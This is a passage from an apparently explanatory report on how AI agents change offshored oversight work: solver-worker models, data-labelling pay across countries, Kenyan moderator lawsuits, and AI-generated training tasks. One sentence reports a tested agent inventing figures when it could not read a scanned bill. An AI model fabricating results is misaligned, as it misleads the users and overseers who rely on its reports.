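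Making AI more expensive to protect the clerks would also harm the clinic's patients. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) conclude that taxes or other measures that raise AI prices would hurt consumers, whose access is already limited, and protect workers only a little. Levy Yeyati, like Athey and Scott Morton, puts more weight on getting suppliers to charge less, since a lower fee leaves more of the saving in the country. An importing country could do this by encouraging rival suppliers or keeping open models available.

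## Which countries supply the people who handle what agents cannot

A firm that gives its routine queries to agents still needs people for the ones the agents can't settle. Economists modelled this division of work long before AI agents existed. Luis Garicano introduced the basic model in 2000, and he and Rossi-Hansberg later extended it to people with different amounts of knowledge. The model estimates how many overseers a firm needs, and later versions cover where those overseers live.

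### Workers, solvers and the span formula

In the model, every task brings a problem, and nobody knows how hard it is until someone tries it. A worker tries first and passes problems that are too hard to a solver, a more knowledgeable person who works only on these exceptions. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, explain that this arrangement suits work that depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and can't fully write down. For example, a call centre can't recognise hard queries in advance and send them straight to its best people, so less knowledgeable staff attempt every query and pass on the ones they can't solve.

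Let z be the share of problems a worker can solve. Let h be the time a solver spends on each problem passed up, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a task. Each worker uses h × (1 − z) of a solver's time, so one solver can support this many workers:

n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

If h is 0.5, a solver can support 10 workers who solve 80 percent of problems themselves, or 40 workers who solve 95 percent. Solvers spend time on every problem they receive, even when they don't know the answer.

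A solver's knowledge is worth more in a larger team. In the time a worker spends on one task, a solver who can answer one more problem in every hundred adds 0.1 solved tasks in a team with ten workers and 0.4 in a team with forty. Firms compete for more knowledgeable solvers, so in the model pay rises faster with knowledge among solvers than among workers.

### Better agents need fewer overseers

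Agents can take the workers' place in the formula. Because an agent may work many times faster than a person, it is easier to count tasks than agents. If each task would take a person an hour and a firm has N of them, then:

solver hours = N × h × (1 − z)

If solvers spend half an hour on each task that agents fail (h = 0.5), then for every 10,000 tasks they work 1,000 hours when agents solve 80 percent and 250 hours when agents solve 95 percent. To keep the same solvers busy, the firm would have to run 40,000 tasks at 95 percent and 200,000 at 99 percent. Better agents therefore create more work for solvers only if the number of tasks grows proportionally faster than the failure rate falls.

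That seems unlikely for refunds, since an American shop's customers return a limited number of boots. Quicker answers might bring in more queries, but probably not four times as many. Software is a better candidate, because companies have long lists of programs they would build if building them cost less.

The formula also holds only if agents recognise their own failures. One of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested made up the numbers when it couldn't read a scanned bill, whereas a clerk would usually ask someone. If a person has to spend six minutes checking every result as well as solving the problems passed up, the 10,000 tasks take 2,000 hours of oversight at an 80 percent success rate and 1,250 at 95 percent, a fall of 38 percent instead of 75 percent. Nobody can then oversee more than ten tasks an hour, however good the agents become.

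An article from IESE, the Spanish business school where Ide and Talamàs work, describes a similar problem in academic publishing. Journals can barely keep up with the growing number of AI-generated papers, because human reviewers still have to decide which are worth publishing.

Checking an agent's work and solving the problems it cannot may also require different people. Comparing a refund with the returns policy takes less knowledge than settling a dispute the agent could not resolve. A firm could use workers in Manila for the first task and workers in Ohio for the second.

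### Northern solvers and southern workers

*Offshoring in a Knowledge Economy* (Antràs, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) uses the model to compare two situations in a world divided into a North and a South, where the North has more people with a lot of knowledge. In the first, teams can't cross the border. In the second, cross-border teams cost no more than local ones, and northern solvers form teams with southern workers.

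All southern workers then get better solvers than before, but only the best northern workers do. Wage inequality rises in the South and may rise in the North. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* describes a similar pattern, in which multinational companies put call centres in India and the Philippines and kept research labs and senior sales staff in the United States.

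The earlier wage comparisons treated reviewers in Ohio and Manila as equally good. In this model they differ in knowledge, and the rich country supplies the solvers because more of its people can handle hard problems. Besides schooling, that knowledge would include familiarity with American tax law or a client's contracts, both of which people in Manila can acquire.

Hiring a cheaper solver saves a firm less as agents improve. At the earlier wages of $40 an hour for an American and $12 for an Indian hired from the United States, the Indian solver saves $280 per 100 one-hour tasks when agents solve 80 percent of them, and $70 when agents solve 95 percent. If the American can solve 99 of every 100 tasks and the Indian 97, hiring the Indian leaves two more tasks unsolved in both cases, because neither agent can do those two. Hiring the American is then worthwhile if an unsolved task costs the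 firm more than $140 with the weaker agents, or more than $35 with the better ones. Firms might therefore bring the hardest oversight work home as agents improve, even if wages don't change.

Poor countries can supply solvers too. Antràs, Rossi-Hansberg and Garicano (2008), in *Organizing Offshoring*, argue that offshoring depends on the skills of middle managers in the country that receives the work, because they solve routine problems that would otherwise reach top managers abroad. If workers in Manila pass up 20 of every 100 problems and a local supervisor settles 15, only five reach the solver in Ohio, who can then support four times as many workers. Escalation teams in call centres do this job. But an agent that improves from handling 80 percent of problems to 95 percent reduces the Ohio solver's work by the same amount, so better agents compete with Manila's supervisors as well as its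 front-line staff.

### Agents that know as much as a worker or a solver

Ide and Talamàs add agents to the model of a single economy. Every agent has the same fixed amount of knowledge and can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do. It can work alone, work under a human solver or act as a solver itself. Computing is so plentiful that there aren't enough people to team up with all the agents, and some agents work alone. Competition therefore sets the price of an agent at the value of what it produces alone.

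The effects depend on the agents' level of knowledge. Basic agents, which have the same knowledge as people who were workers before AI, are a cheap source of extra workers, so workers' wages fall and firms want more solvers to support their larger teams. The most knowledgeable workers become solvers. The best existing solvers switch to overseeing agents, which leaves the remaining human workers with less knowledgeable solvers than before.

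Advanced agents know as much as people who used to be solvers. They make expert help cheap, so firms want more workers to use it, and the least knowledgeable solvers go back to routine work. For example, someone who can solve half of all problems produces 0.5 solved tasks per unit of time when working alone. If helping with one problem takes half a unit of time (h = 0.5), one agent that can solve 85 percent of problems can support four such people. Each then produces 0.85, pays a quarter of the agent's price and keeps about 0.64, compared with 0.5 when working alone.

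*The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models two regions. Before AI, the Advanced Economy specialised in solving problems and the Emerging Economy in routine work. All the computing is in the Advanced Economy.

Basic agents reduce offshoring because they do the routine work that the Emerging Economy used to sell. An American solver who oversaw people in Manila can oversee agents instead. Some of Manila's most knowledgeable workers become solvers themselves, overseeing local staff or agents. If enough of them do, the Emerging Economy could begin to export problem-solving, reversing the old pattern of trade.

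Advanced agents increase offshoring from the Advanced Economy to the Emerging Economy. They add to the Advanced Economy's supply of solvers, because the computing power is there. More solvers need more workers to bring them problems, and many of the available workers are in the Emerging Economy. A worker in Manila, for example, now passes hard problems to a machine abroad.

Weak agents therefore create solver jobs in poor countries, while strong agents take them away. Ide and Talamàs note that the same agent can be weak in a rich economy and strong in a developing one, because people need less knowledge to become solvers where fewer people have much of it. If h is 0.5 and people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the dividing line between workers and solvers is about 0.76. If a poorer country's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, its line is about 0.68. An agent with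 knowledge of 0.72 would be a good worker in the first country and a solver in the second.

These results are theoretical. *Replication Code for: The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (2025) reproduces the paper's figures from the model without outside data, so the figures are not evidence of how much work would move.

### Rules on what agents may do alone

Ide and Talamàs also consider laws that let agents advise people but not work alone. A worldwide rule would shift AI's benefits towards less skilled workers, because agents would stop competing with them for routine work and would give them cheap advice. In the single-economy version, some computing sits idle under such a rule, so its price falls to zero. The rule would also reduce total output.

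A rule against autonomous agents in the Emerging Economy alone does little for its less skilled workers, because agents in the Advanced Economy can still do the work that the Emerging Economy used to export. Computing also keeps its price because it is still useful in the Advanced Economy. The rule harms the Emerging Economy's most knowledgeable people, who can't use autonomous agents as workers. In conference slides also called *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) conclude that only the countries where the computing is located can meaningfully regulate autonomy.

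This argument is convincing for exported work, since an American shop could still use an autonomous agent in Ohio if the Philippines banned them. It is less convincing for work with local customers, because India could require its banks to have a person approve each loan wherever the agent runs. Countries with many customers also have power that doesn't depend on computing. For example, the FCC's proposed limits on foreign call centres would control who may serve Americans.

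### Distance, licences and a limited supply of tasks

The two-region model assumes that sending a problem abroad adds no time or expense. In practice, a solver abroad may need longer to understand a case, but with a five-to-one wage gap, that solver can take much longer and still cost less. In Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's model, a wage gap can likewise outweigh the added cost of doing work abroad. Distance alone is therefore unlikely to keep solvers in rich countries.

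Licensing and liability rules could keep some of this work in rich countries. The model assumes that a solver needs only knowledge, but a US tax dispute or a prescription may need someone with an American licence, and a company may want someone under the jurisdiction of its own courts if something goes wrong. Firms can still split the work, for example by having an accountant in Manila prepare a case and an American approve it. The rules therefore probably keep the final decision in the rich country but allow much of the preparation to be done elsewhere.

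The assumption about how much work exists matters most when agents are advanced. Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more tasks than people and agents together could do, so it is always worth employing everyone. They also examine what happens if computing outgrows the supply of tasks. In that case, everyone who knows less than the agents loses their job, and the most knowledgeable people handle what the agents can't. With advanced agents and a fixed number of refund queries, a shop would give the queries to the agents instead of hiring more clerks in Manila backed by agents.

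### What uneven agents leave for people

Both papers also rank people and agents on a single scale, so a solver can do everything a worker can and more. Real agents have uneven abilities. An agent might know the returns law of every American state but fail to notice that a customer's photograph shows a different pair of boots.

*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models problems as having two dimensions. Agents know more than people in one dimension and less in the other, and a person receives only the problems that agents have failed to solve. The value of an hour of the person's time is the chance of solving one of those problems. The table shows an invented example with 100 problems, in which the agent improves in its weaker dimension.

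| Out of 100 problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both could solve | 40 | 45 |
| Only the agent could solve | 35 | 40 |
| Only the person could solve | 15 | 10 |
| Neither could solve | 10 | 5 |
| Passed to the person | 25 | 15 |
| Share of those that the person solves | 60% | 67% |

The agent can now solve five problems that previously needed a person and five that used to waste the person's time. The person now sees 15 problems instead of 25, so the firm needs fewer hours of their time, but each hour is worth more.

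The result can also be the opposite. If the agent had learned to solve ten of the problems that only the person could solve and two that neither could, the person would solve five of the 13 remaining problems, or 38 percent. Someone who can solve 55 percent of fresh problems would then do better to work on those than on the agent's failures.

The outcome also depends on whether people can build on an agent's unfinished work. If they always can, the two together can solve some problems that neither could solve alone. Any improvement in the agent's weak areas then lowers the value of the person's time, because the agent now handles alone problems that the two could have solved together. Ide and Talamàs suggest that this kind of cooperation is still hard, and quote the mathematician Terence Tao on how rarely AI tools make useful partial progress. But it is already common in some freelance software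 work, where clients pay developers to finish what AI tools began, as one of Hasan's interviewees described. Better agents are therefore a greater threat to those developers than Tao's description would suggest.

Where a firm hires people to handle an agent's failures depends partly on the kind of failure. If the agent fails on an obscure point of contract law, the firm needs a scarce and expensive specialist, who may well live in the United States. If it fails because it can't phone a courier or notice the wrong boots, any careful clerk can take over, and the firm can hire one where wages are lowest. An agent can therefore know far more than a clerk in Manila and still need that clerk's help, which weakens the prediction that rich countries will supply the solvers.

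### Which case fits the agents of 2026

In customer service, the agents of 2026 look most like basic agents, because firms have them handle requests first and pass on to people those they cannot resolve. Ide and Talamàs interpret earlier evidence in the same way. They cite a study in which job postings for entry-level office work fell after ChatGPT's release, while postings for jobs that need more knowledge rose. Betai and Chen found a similar change in freelance contracts, with fewer jobs in skills exposed to AI and more complex work in the jobs that remained. But both findings are mostly about chatbots, and a weak economy could have had some of the same effects.

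The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied in the Philippines was closer to a solver, since it gave new staff some of the best workers' knowledge. The least skilled workers gained most, as Ide and Talamàs expect when AI can only advise. The same shop could now use one model as an agent for simple refunds and as an adviser to the clerk who handles the rest.

OpenAI's agents are also hard to place on a single scale, because their success rates vary so much by type of research task. An agent could be a solver for one kind of programming and a poor worker for another.

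The trade predictions are still untested. The basic case implies that offshoring will fall and poor countries will move into problem-solving. Philippine contact centres instead added workers in 2025 and showed little sign of moving to higher-value work. That could mean the model is wrong, but these firms had barely begun to use agents. Foreign-owned centres in India are taking on more critical functions, as the basic case implies, but low pay for skilled staff could explain this without AI.

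For routine office work, the basic case is the better guide for now, except that the leftover problems often need attention or access to a system rather than rare knowledge. Poor countries could therefore supply many of the people who handle these problems, even where the model predicts they would be in rich countries. This may not last, because agents are improving quickly. If Ide and Talamàs are right that the dividing line is lower in developing economies, agents will start to replace solvers in India and the Philippines before they do so in the United States.

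## Data labelling as the first offshored oversight work

AI companies were deciding where to hire human checkers long before they had agents to supervise. In data labelling, people produce, rate or correct the examples that companies use to train and test AI models. This is oversight work done before a model reaches customers, and it has the longest record of companies choosing checkers by wage.

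### What labellers do

The oldest kind of labelling is tagging, such as drawing boxes around the pedestrians in a photograph. For chatbots, a labeller reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to write answers like it. Labellers also write example answers for the AI to imitate. For agents, they review a record of everything the agent did. If a refund agent found the right order but applied an expired returns policy, the labeller marks the policy step as the first mistake and writes what the agent should have done.

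AI companies also commission whole practice tasks for agents. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a data team makes them. The team runs a model on existing tasks, reads the records to find where it went wrong, writes new tasks aimed at those weaknesses and tests each one before delivery. Each task needs instructions, a working software environment and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. An expert has to decide what counts as a correct result.

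The cost of labelling training data is spread across the many customers who use the model, whereas a reviewer in Manila who checks every refund adds to the cost of every query. If a specialist earning $150 an hour spends ten hours on training tasks and customers then use the model a million times, the specialist's pay adds 0.15 cents to each use. AI companies can therefore afford very expensive labellers when expertise improves the model, but they have a strong reason to look for low wages when they need millions of simple labels.

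### From the AI company to the worker

AI companies rarely employ labellers directly. They pay contractors such as Scale AI or Sama, both based in San Francisco, which find the workers. Some contractors run offices with salaried staff, as call centres do. Others run websites where people do small tasks from home and earn a few cents or dollars for each one. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) finds that most workers use such sites, including Appen, Clickworker, Microworkers and Microsoft's UHRS, and that the sites treat them as independent suppliers.

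Malgwi, Mathenge and Okinyi (2025), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, found data work in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, involving 17 major firms whose clients are mostly North American and European. Workers typically had short-term contracts. A review, *The Consensus Trap* (2026), reports that about 60 percent of potential labellers in emerging economies have only a smartphone, while most labelling software needs a computer. Contractors looking for low wages therefore still hire people who are better off than many of their neighbours.

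AI companies often use several contractors and can drop one quickly. In June 2025 OpenAI said it was phasing out its work with Scale AI, days after Meta had invested billions of dollars in the contractor and hired its founder. According to Fortune (2025), Scale supplied only a small part of OpenAI's data and OpenAI was already reducing its use of the company. A worker several steps down the chain can lose a project for reasons unrelated to pay or the quality of the work.

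### From ImageNet to ChatGPT

ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs, helped start the modern boom in AI. Its creator, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, first planned to pay American undergraduates $10 an hour to find and label the pictures, but calculated that this would take 90 years, according to a 2017 Quartz article. Her team instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website Amazon opened in 2005 for hiring people to do small tasks, and about 49,000 people in 167 countries labelled the pictures.

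Most of Mechanical Turk's workers were in the United States, with India a distant second, so cheap labelling did not begin as purely offshore work. Kotaro Hara and colleagues measured the pay in 2018 using records of 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 percent earned more than the American minimum wage of $7.25. Workers were not paid for time spent searching for tasks or working on tasks they abandoned, which lowered these figures.

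For their book *Ghost Work* (2019), Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri surveyed and interviewed workers in the United States and India who used Mechanical Turk and three similar services. They found that workers helped one another find good tasks and avoid bad clients, which the websites didn't do. They also argued that automation keeps creating new work, because once software can handle one kind of task, companies use it for harder ones and need people to deal with its failures. Labelling has followed this pattern so far, moving from photographs to chatbot answers and then to agents' work. The argument doesn't cover how many people the new work will need or where they will live.

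Contractors later built their own websites and recruited in poorer countries. Hyperinflation in Venezuela made the salaries of many educated people with internet connections nearly worthless, and labelling sites paid in dollars. Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández described in MIT Technology Review in 2022 how the country became a major source of labellers. In the Philippines, at least 10,000 people worked for Remotasks, a site owned by Scale AI, according to a 2023 Washington Post investigation. Of the 36 workers the newspaper interviewed, 34 said that Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished work.

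Workers in some of the same countries also rated chatbot answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In a small survey of these contractors, published with the model in 2022, Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, ahead of Americans.

The best-known case is in Kenya, where OpenAI hired Sama to label examples of violent, sexual and hateful text to train a filter for its models. TIME reported in 2023 that the Kenyan workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, or 11 to 16 percent of the $12.50 hourly price in OpenAI's contract. Sama replied that the price also covered premises, benefits, managers and quality checkers. One worker described the experience as torture, according to Wikipedia's *Sama (company)*.

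After TIME's report, Fairwork, an Oxford project that rates employers of platform workers, studied Sama and gave it 5 points out of 10. Fairwork scores pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation, and awards a point only when it finds enough evidence that a company meets a basic standard.

Newer studies often recruit participants through workers' groups. Malgwi, Mathenge and Okinyi belong to a union of African content moderators. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025 through a chat channel set up by a local workers' collective. People with complaints are more likely to join such groups, so these studies are better evidence of the problems workers face than of how common each problem is.

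### Specialists and everyone else

Since about 2024, AI companies have needed fewer simple labels from people and more help from experts. A model that can already recognise a pedestrian or write a polite email learns little from someone confirming that it did so correctly, but it can still learn from a tax lawyer who finds an error in its reasoning or a programmer who writes a task it usually fails.

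These experts earn far more than earlier labellers. Mercor, an American company that recruits professionals to train AI models, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. That month Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models and write instructions for its AI. According to Business Insider, Elon Musk's company xAI had just cut about 500 general labellers while announcing plans for ten times as many specialists.

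Ordinary labelling still pays very little. Kenyan data labellers often earn just a few dollars a day, according to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026). One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job writing messages to lonely people for a sex chatbot service. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress.

The table compares hourly pay for several kinds of work. It includes content moderators, who decide whether posts break a social network's rules, because they worked for the same contractor, Sama, and did similar checking. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports their pay as 60,000 shillings ($414) a month. The hourly figure assumes 22 eight-hour days a month. The three rows for YouTube comments come from *GENDIS* (2026), a study of how people discuss gender online, and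 assume an eight-hour day.

| Work | Country and period | Pay an hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling toxic text for OpenAI | Kenya, 2021–22 | $1.32 to $2 after tax | TIME |
| Moderating Facebook posts | Kenya, to 2023 | about $2.35 | ABC News |
| Labelling YouTube comments | India, 2026 | about $0.55 | *GENDIS* |
| Labelling YouTube comments | Nigeria, 2026 | about $1.08 | *GENDIS* |
| Labelling YouTube comments | Kenya, 2026 | $1.31 to $1.74 | *GENDIS* |
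| Specialist work through Mercor | Several countries, 2025 | more than $85 on average | Mercor |
| Financial models for OpenAI | Former investment bankers, 2025 | $150 | Bloomberg |

The bankers earned more than 60 times as much as the Facebook moderators. This gap reflects differences in country, skill and task, so it doesn't measure how much less a Kenyan banker would earn for the same work.

### Does the same work pay less in India or Kenya?

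*GENDIS* comes closest to comparing pay for the same work across countries. Three people in each of three countries spent 10 to 12 hours each labelling comments from their own country. The institution running the study paid its standard consultant rates, which vary by country and consultant level. Kenyan labellers earned the equivalent of $10.47 to $13.92 a day, about 2.4 to 3.2 times the $4.40 that Indian labellers earned.

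Education explains at most part of this gap. All three Kenyans had at least an undergraduate degree, in fields such as engineering and law. Two of the Indians had degrees and were studying for further ones, while the third was still an undergraduate. The Kenyans were older on average and may have had a higher consultant level. But the rates explicitly depended on the country, and the Nigerian rate of $8.60 fell between the other two. The sample is tiny and covers only low-wage countries, but it shows that an institution paying local rates could set very different prices for the same task, even for people with similar schooling.

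Pay can also differ within a single office. In 2025 Telus, a Canadian contractor that moderated content for Meta in Barcelona, laid off 2,062 workers when Meta ended the contract. More than half had already started legal action alleging that their pay depended on language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). Paying more for a language that few people in Spain speak wouldn't necessarily be discrimination. But if origin itself affected pay, labour arbitrage continued after the workers moved to a rich country.

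There is less evidence on specialists. Mercor's average pay covers all its workers, so it is little help in comparing an Indian doctor's pay with an American's. An AI company would save money by hiring an Indian doctor who judges medical answers as well as an American for half the pay. But specialist pay adds so little to the cost of each use of a model that the company may prefer to avoid any risk to quality, or may want someone who knows American law, billing or medical practice. If Indian specialists do get the same work, competition among AI companies could push their pay closer to American rates, since remote experts can work for any of them.

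### Is local pay fair pay?

Contractors compare their pay with local alternatives. Sama has said that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support (Associated Press, 2026). Its founder, Leila Janah, argued that paying much more would "distort local labor markets", according to *Meta & Sama lawsuit*, a case summary from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The worry is that a contractor paying American wages in Nairobi would draw teachers and nurses out of schools and hospitals.

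The pay claim fits the moderators' figures. In 2022 the minimum wage for a general labourer in Nairobi was roughly 15,000 shillings a month, and the moderators said they earned 60,000, which is also more than the average Filipino call-centre agent earns. The claim fits OpenAI's project less well. TIME gave the minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist as $1.52 an hour, more than the lowest-paid labellers took home, though the labellers' pay was after tax.

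Daniel Motaung, a South African who developed post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression after moderating Facebook posts for Sama, argued in court that job advertisements had misled applicants with terms such as "call centre agent". Sama denies the allegations. If he is right, workers did not know what they were accepting, so their taking the job is weak evidence that it was better than their alternatives.

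Comparing pay with the local minimum wage also suits some workers better than others. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, describes a moderator who had taught science to university students in another country. Four times a labourer's wage is less impressive for someone with that background. Motaung's lawsuit instead compares outsourced moderators with Meta's own employees, and seeks the same pay scale and health care for both.

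Janah's argument is stronger against paying Californian wages in Nairobi than against paying somewhat more or paying for better care. A labeller whose pay rose from $2 to $3 an hour would still have earned less than a quarter of OpenAI's contract price. Counselling and shorter shifts for labellers who view violent material would raise the cost of the work without affecting teachers' wages.

### Models that write and check the training data

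Labelling is being automated too. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes practice tasks for computer-using agents without human labellers. One model proposes a simple step, such as opening a spreadsheet, and others carry it out. Another model judges from screenshots whether the step succeeded. If it only partly succeeded, a further model rewrites the instruction to match what happened. After several steps, a model combines them into a single long task. The result is a difficult task with a worked solution, because the system solved it one easy step at a time.

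A machine-generated task and its solution cost about $0.60. Xie and colleagues estimate that people needed 2 to 17 hours to create each task in three older collections. At $2 to $25 an hour, each of those tasks would cost $4 to $425. The lowest estimate is nearly seven times the machine's cost. A person who needed two hours per task would have to work for less than 30 cents an hour to compete, about half the Indian rate in the table.

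Quality is harder to compare. People checked a random sample of 100 tasks and agreed 88 percent of the time with the model's verdict on whether the agent had succeeded. In a separate test, the model wrongly accepted 12 percent of attempts that had narrowly failed, for example by saving a file under almost the right name. An AI company might accept that many errors in bulk training data but not in a test of medical advice. Like call-centre analysts who review a sample of calls, the people who checked the 100 tasks needed far less time than labelling every task would have taken.

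AutoDataBench sets a harder test, asking whether an agent can do a data team's job. Luo and colleagues gave five agents 24 existing tasks in areas such as software, science and office work. For each one, the agent also received records of another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempting it. The agent then had 45 minutes to write a new task that exposed the same weaknesses without copying the original. Its score was the product of three parts:

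score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the task has a serious defect, such as a checking program that accepts wrong answers, and 1 otherwise. Difficulty is 1 if DeepSeek solves the new task between one and four times in six attempts, and 0 otherwise. Quality measures how many of the original weaknesses the new task exposes. Because the parts are multiplied, a 0 for the gate or difficulty makes the whole score 0, just as either failure would make the task worthless to a company buying training data.

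No agent scored above 20 out of 100 in 45 minutes. Between 75 and 85 percent of the new tasks failed on difficulty, because DeepSeek solved them too often or never. An author has to run the model on a task to learn how hard it is, then adjust the task, which takes time. When Luo and colleagues gave one agent, Kimi K3, three hours, its score rose from 18 to 54.

| Agent | Cost per attempt | Cost per usable task | Score out of 100 |
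|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.50 | $4.81 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | $1.53 | $10.49 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K3 | $2.23 | $11.88 | 18.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | $3.50 | $18.69 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.77 | $27.69 | 17.7 |
| Kimi K3 with three hours | $7.62 | $12.62 | 54.1 |

The cost per usable task includes the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, produced about ten usable tasks in 48 attempts that cost $5.77 each. If a person needed two hours to write a similar task, these agents would break even at wages between $2.40 and $13.85 an hour, far below a specialist's pay. The lowest of these wages is almost exactly what a Facebook moderator earned in Nairobi. But the people who could write such tasks are mostly specialists, so the agents compete mainly with well-paid labellers, many of them in rich countries.

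Luo and colleagues' figures cover only what the agent spends on writing, not the computing for DeepSeek's attempts or for the model that judges the result. That model is the final judge, but a data company might want an expert to read each task before selling it. DeepSeek's attempts can filter out tasks of the wrong difficulty without anyone reading them, so an expert would need to read only about one in five. If each task took half an hour to read, an expert paid $85 an hour would add about $47 to the cost of each usable task from Kimi K3, four times what the agent costs. An expert paid $2.35 an hour would add about $1.30. Automating the writing therefore makes the price of checking more important and gives AI companies a stronger reason to look for experts in low-wage countries.

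Newer models have come out since the test, and better judgement of difficulty would lower the cost of each usable task. But the agents' job was narrower than that of human teams. The agents had an existing task to imitate and a record of the model's mistakes, while human teams also have to decide which skills to train and what counts as good work in a new field.

### Lawsuits in Kenya

Labellers and moderators have gone furthest in Kenya in testing who is responsible for their working conditions. Motaung tried to form a union at Sama's Nairobi office and was dismissed soon afterwards. Sama said the reason was bullying and coercing colleagues. In May 2022 Motaung sued Sama and Meta in Kenya's labour court, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. Meta replied that it had never employed Motaung and that a Kenyan court had no power over it.

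In January 2023 Sama dismissed more than 180 moderators and announced that it was closing its moderation centre. Meta moved the work to Majorel, a Luxembourg contractor. BHRRC's *Kenya* reports that former Sama moderators applied to Majorel but received no reply. They sued, alleging that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them and that the dismissals were punishment for organising. Meta and Sama said the jobs had become redundant.

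In June 2023 a Kenyan judge ruled that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports the workers. One reason was that the moderators worked in Facebook's own software, according to Conflict of Laws, a site about cross-border legal disputes. The court also ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and Facebook to provide medical and psychological care. These were interim orders, and the full case was still to come. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that both lawsuits could go ahead in Kenya.

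The Kenyan ruling's reasoning matters for AI labelling because labellers often work in software that the client or contractor controls. If using a client's tools and following its instructions made the client an employer, an AI company could no longer leave responsibility for pay and health care to a contractor abroad. Courts in other countries would not have to follow the ruling, though.

The cases have moved slowly since. The labour court postponed a ruling in February 2026. On 27 April, it ruled in favour of 187 former moderators against Meta and Sama, according to an allAfrica summary in Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). Thirty former moderators brought a new claim for 3.6 billion shillings (roughly $28 million), according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. In November, the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, was still calling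 for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing firms, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026).

Kenya's government has its own reason to be cautious, because it wants outsourcing jobs. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that this has effectively put the government on Meta's side. A country that competes for work through low wages can also face pressure to compete through weak enforcement.

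Workers have organised as well as sued. In May 2023, more than 150 people who moderated content for Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, formed a union in Nairobi. Kenya's Data Labelers Association, whose secretary general is Michael Geoffrey Asia, campaigns for better pay, better mental health care and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Workers have less leverage in a strike, though, when a client can find another contractor within weeks.

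### When the work moves

Work has often moved or ended soon after disputes. In April 2025 the Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Majorel was moderating Meta's content from Accra, Ghana, after the lawsuits in Kenya. Base pay there started at about £64 a month, and bonuses could raise it to about £243, still less than the $414 a month that moderators had earned in Nairobi. Lawyers were also preparing cases for the Ghanaian moderators.

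In February 2026, Sama workers who labelled video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses told journalists that they had seen people undressing and having sex. Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating (HapaKenya, 2026). Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the first reports (Ars Technica, *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex*, 2026). Sama announced that 1,108 people would lose their jobs.

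The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it. Sama attributed the end of the contract to changes in its client's programmes. Meta could also have wanted a contractor that kept private footage more secure, which would be a reasonable response to the complaints even though the people who complained lost their jobs as a result. Companies also drop labellers without a visible dispute. Rest of World reported in March 2024 that Remotasks had suddenly closed to workers in Kenya and several other countries with little explanation. In Spain, a union is asking a court to cancel the Barcelona layoffs, which it calls retaliation for the workers' pay claims. Telus cited the end of its contract with Meta.

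After the layoffs, Sama said it would concentrate on data labelling and testing AI models, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. By November it was winding down and selling its assets, and it blamed the lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). If Sama can't pay what the courts award, the moderators' compensation will depend on whether judges continue to treat Meta as their employer.

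## Offshore supervision of AI systems in use

A person who supervises an AI system already in use may have seconds to respond, and a wrong answer takes effect at once, whereas a labeller's mistake can be caught before anyone uses the model. Companies rarely disclose who does this supervision or where. The best-documented case is Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, because a US senator asked it detailed questions.

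### Waymo's assistants in the Philippines

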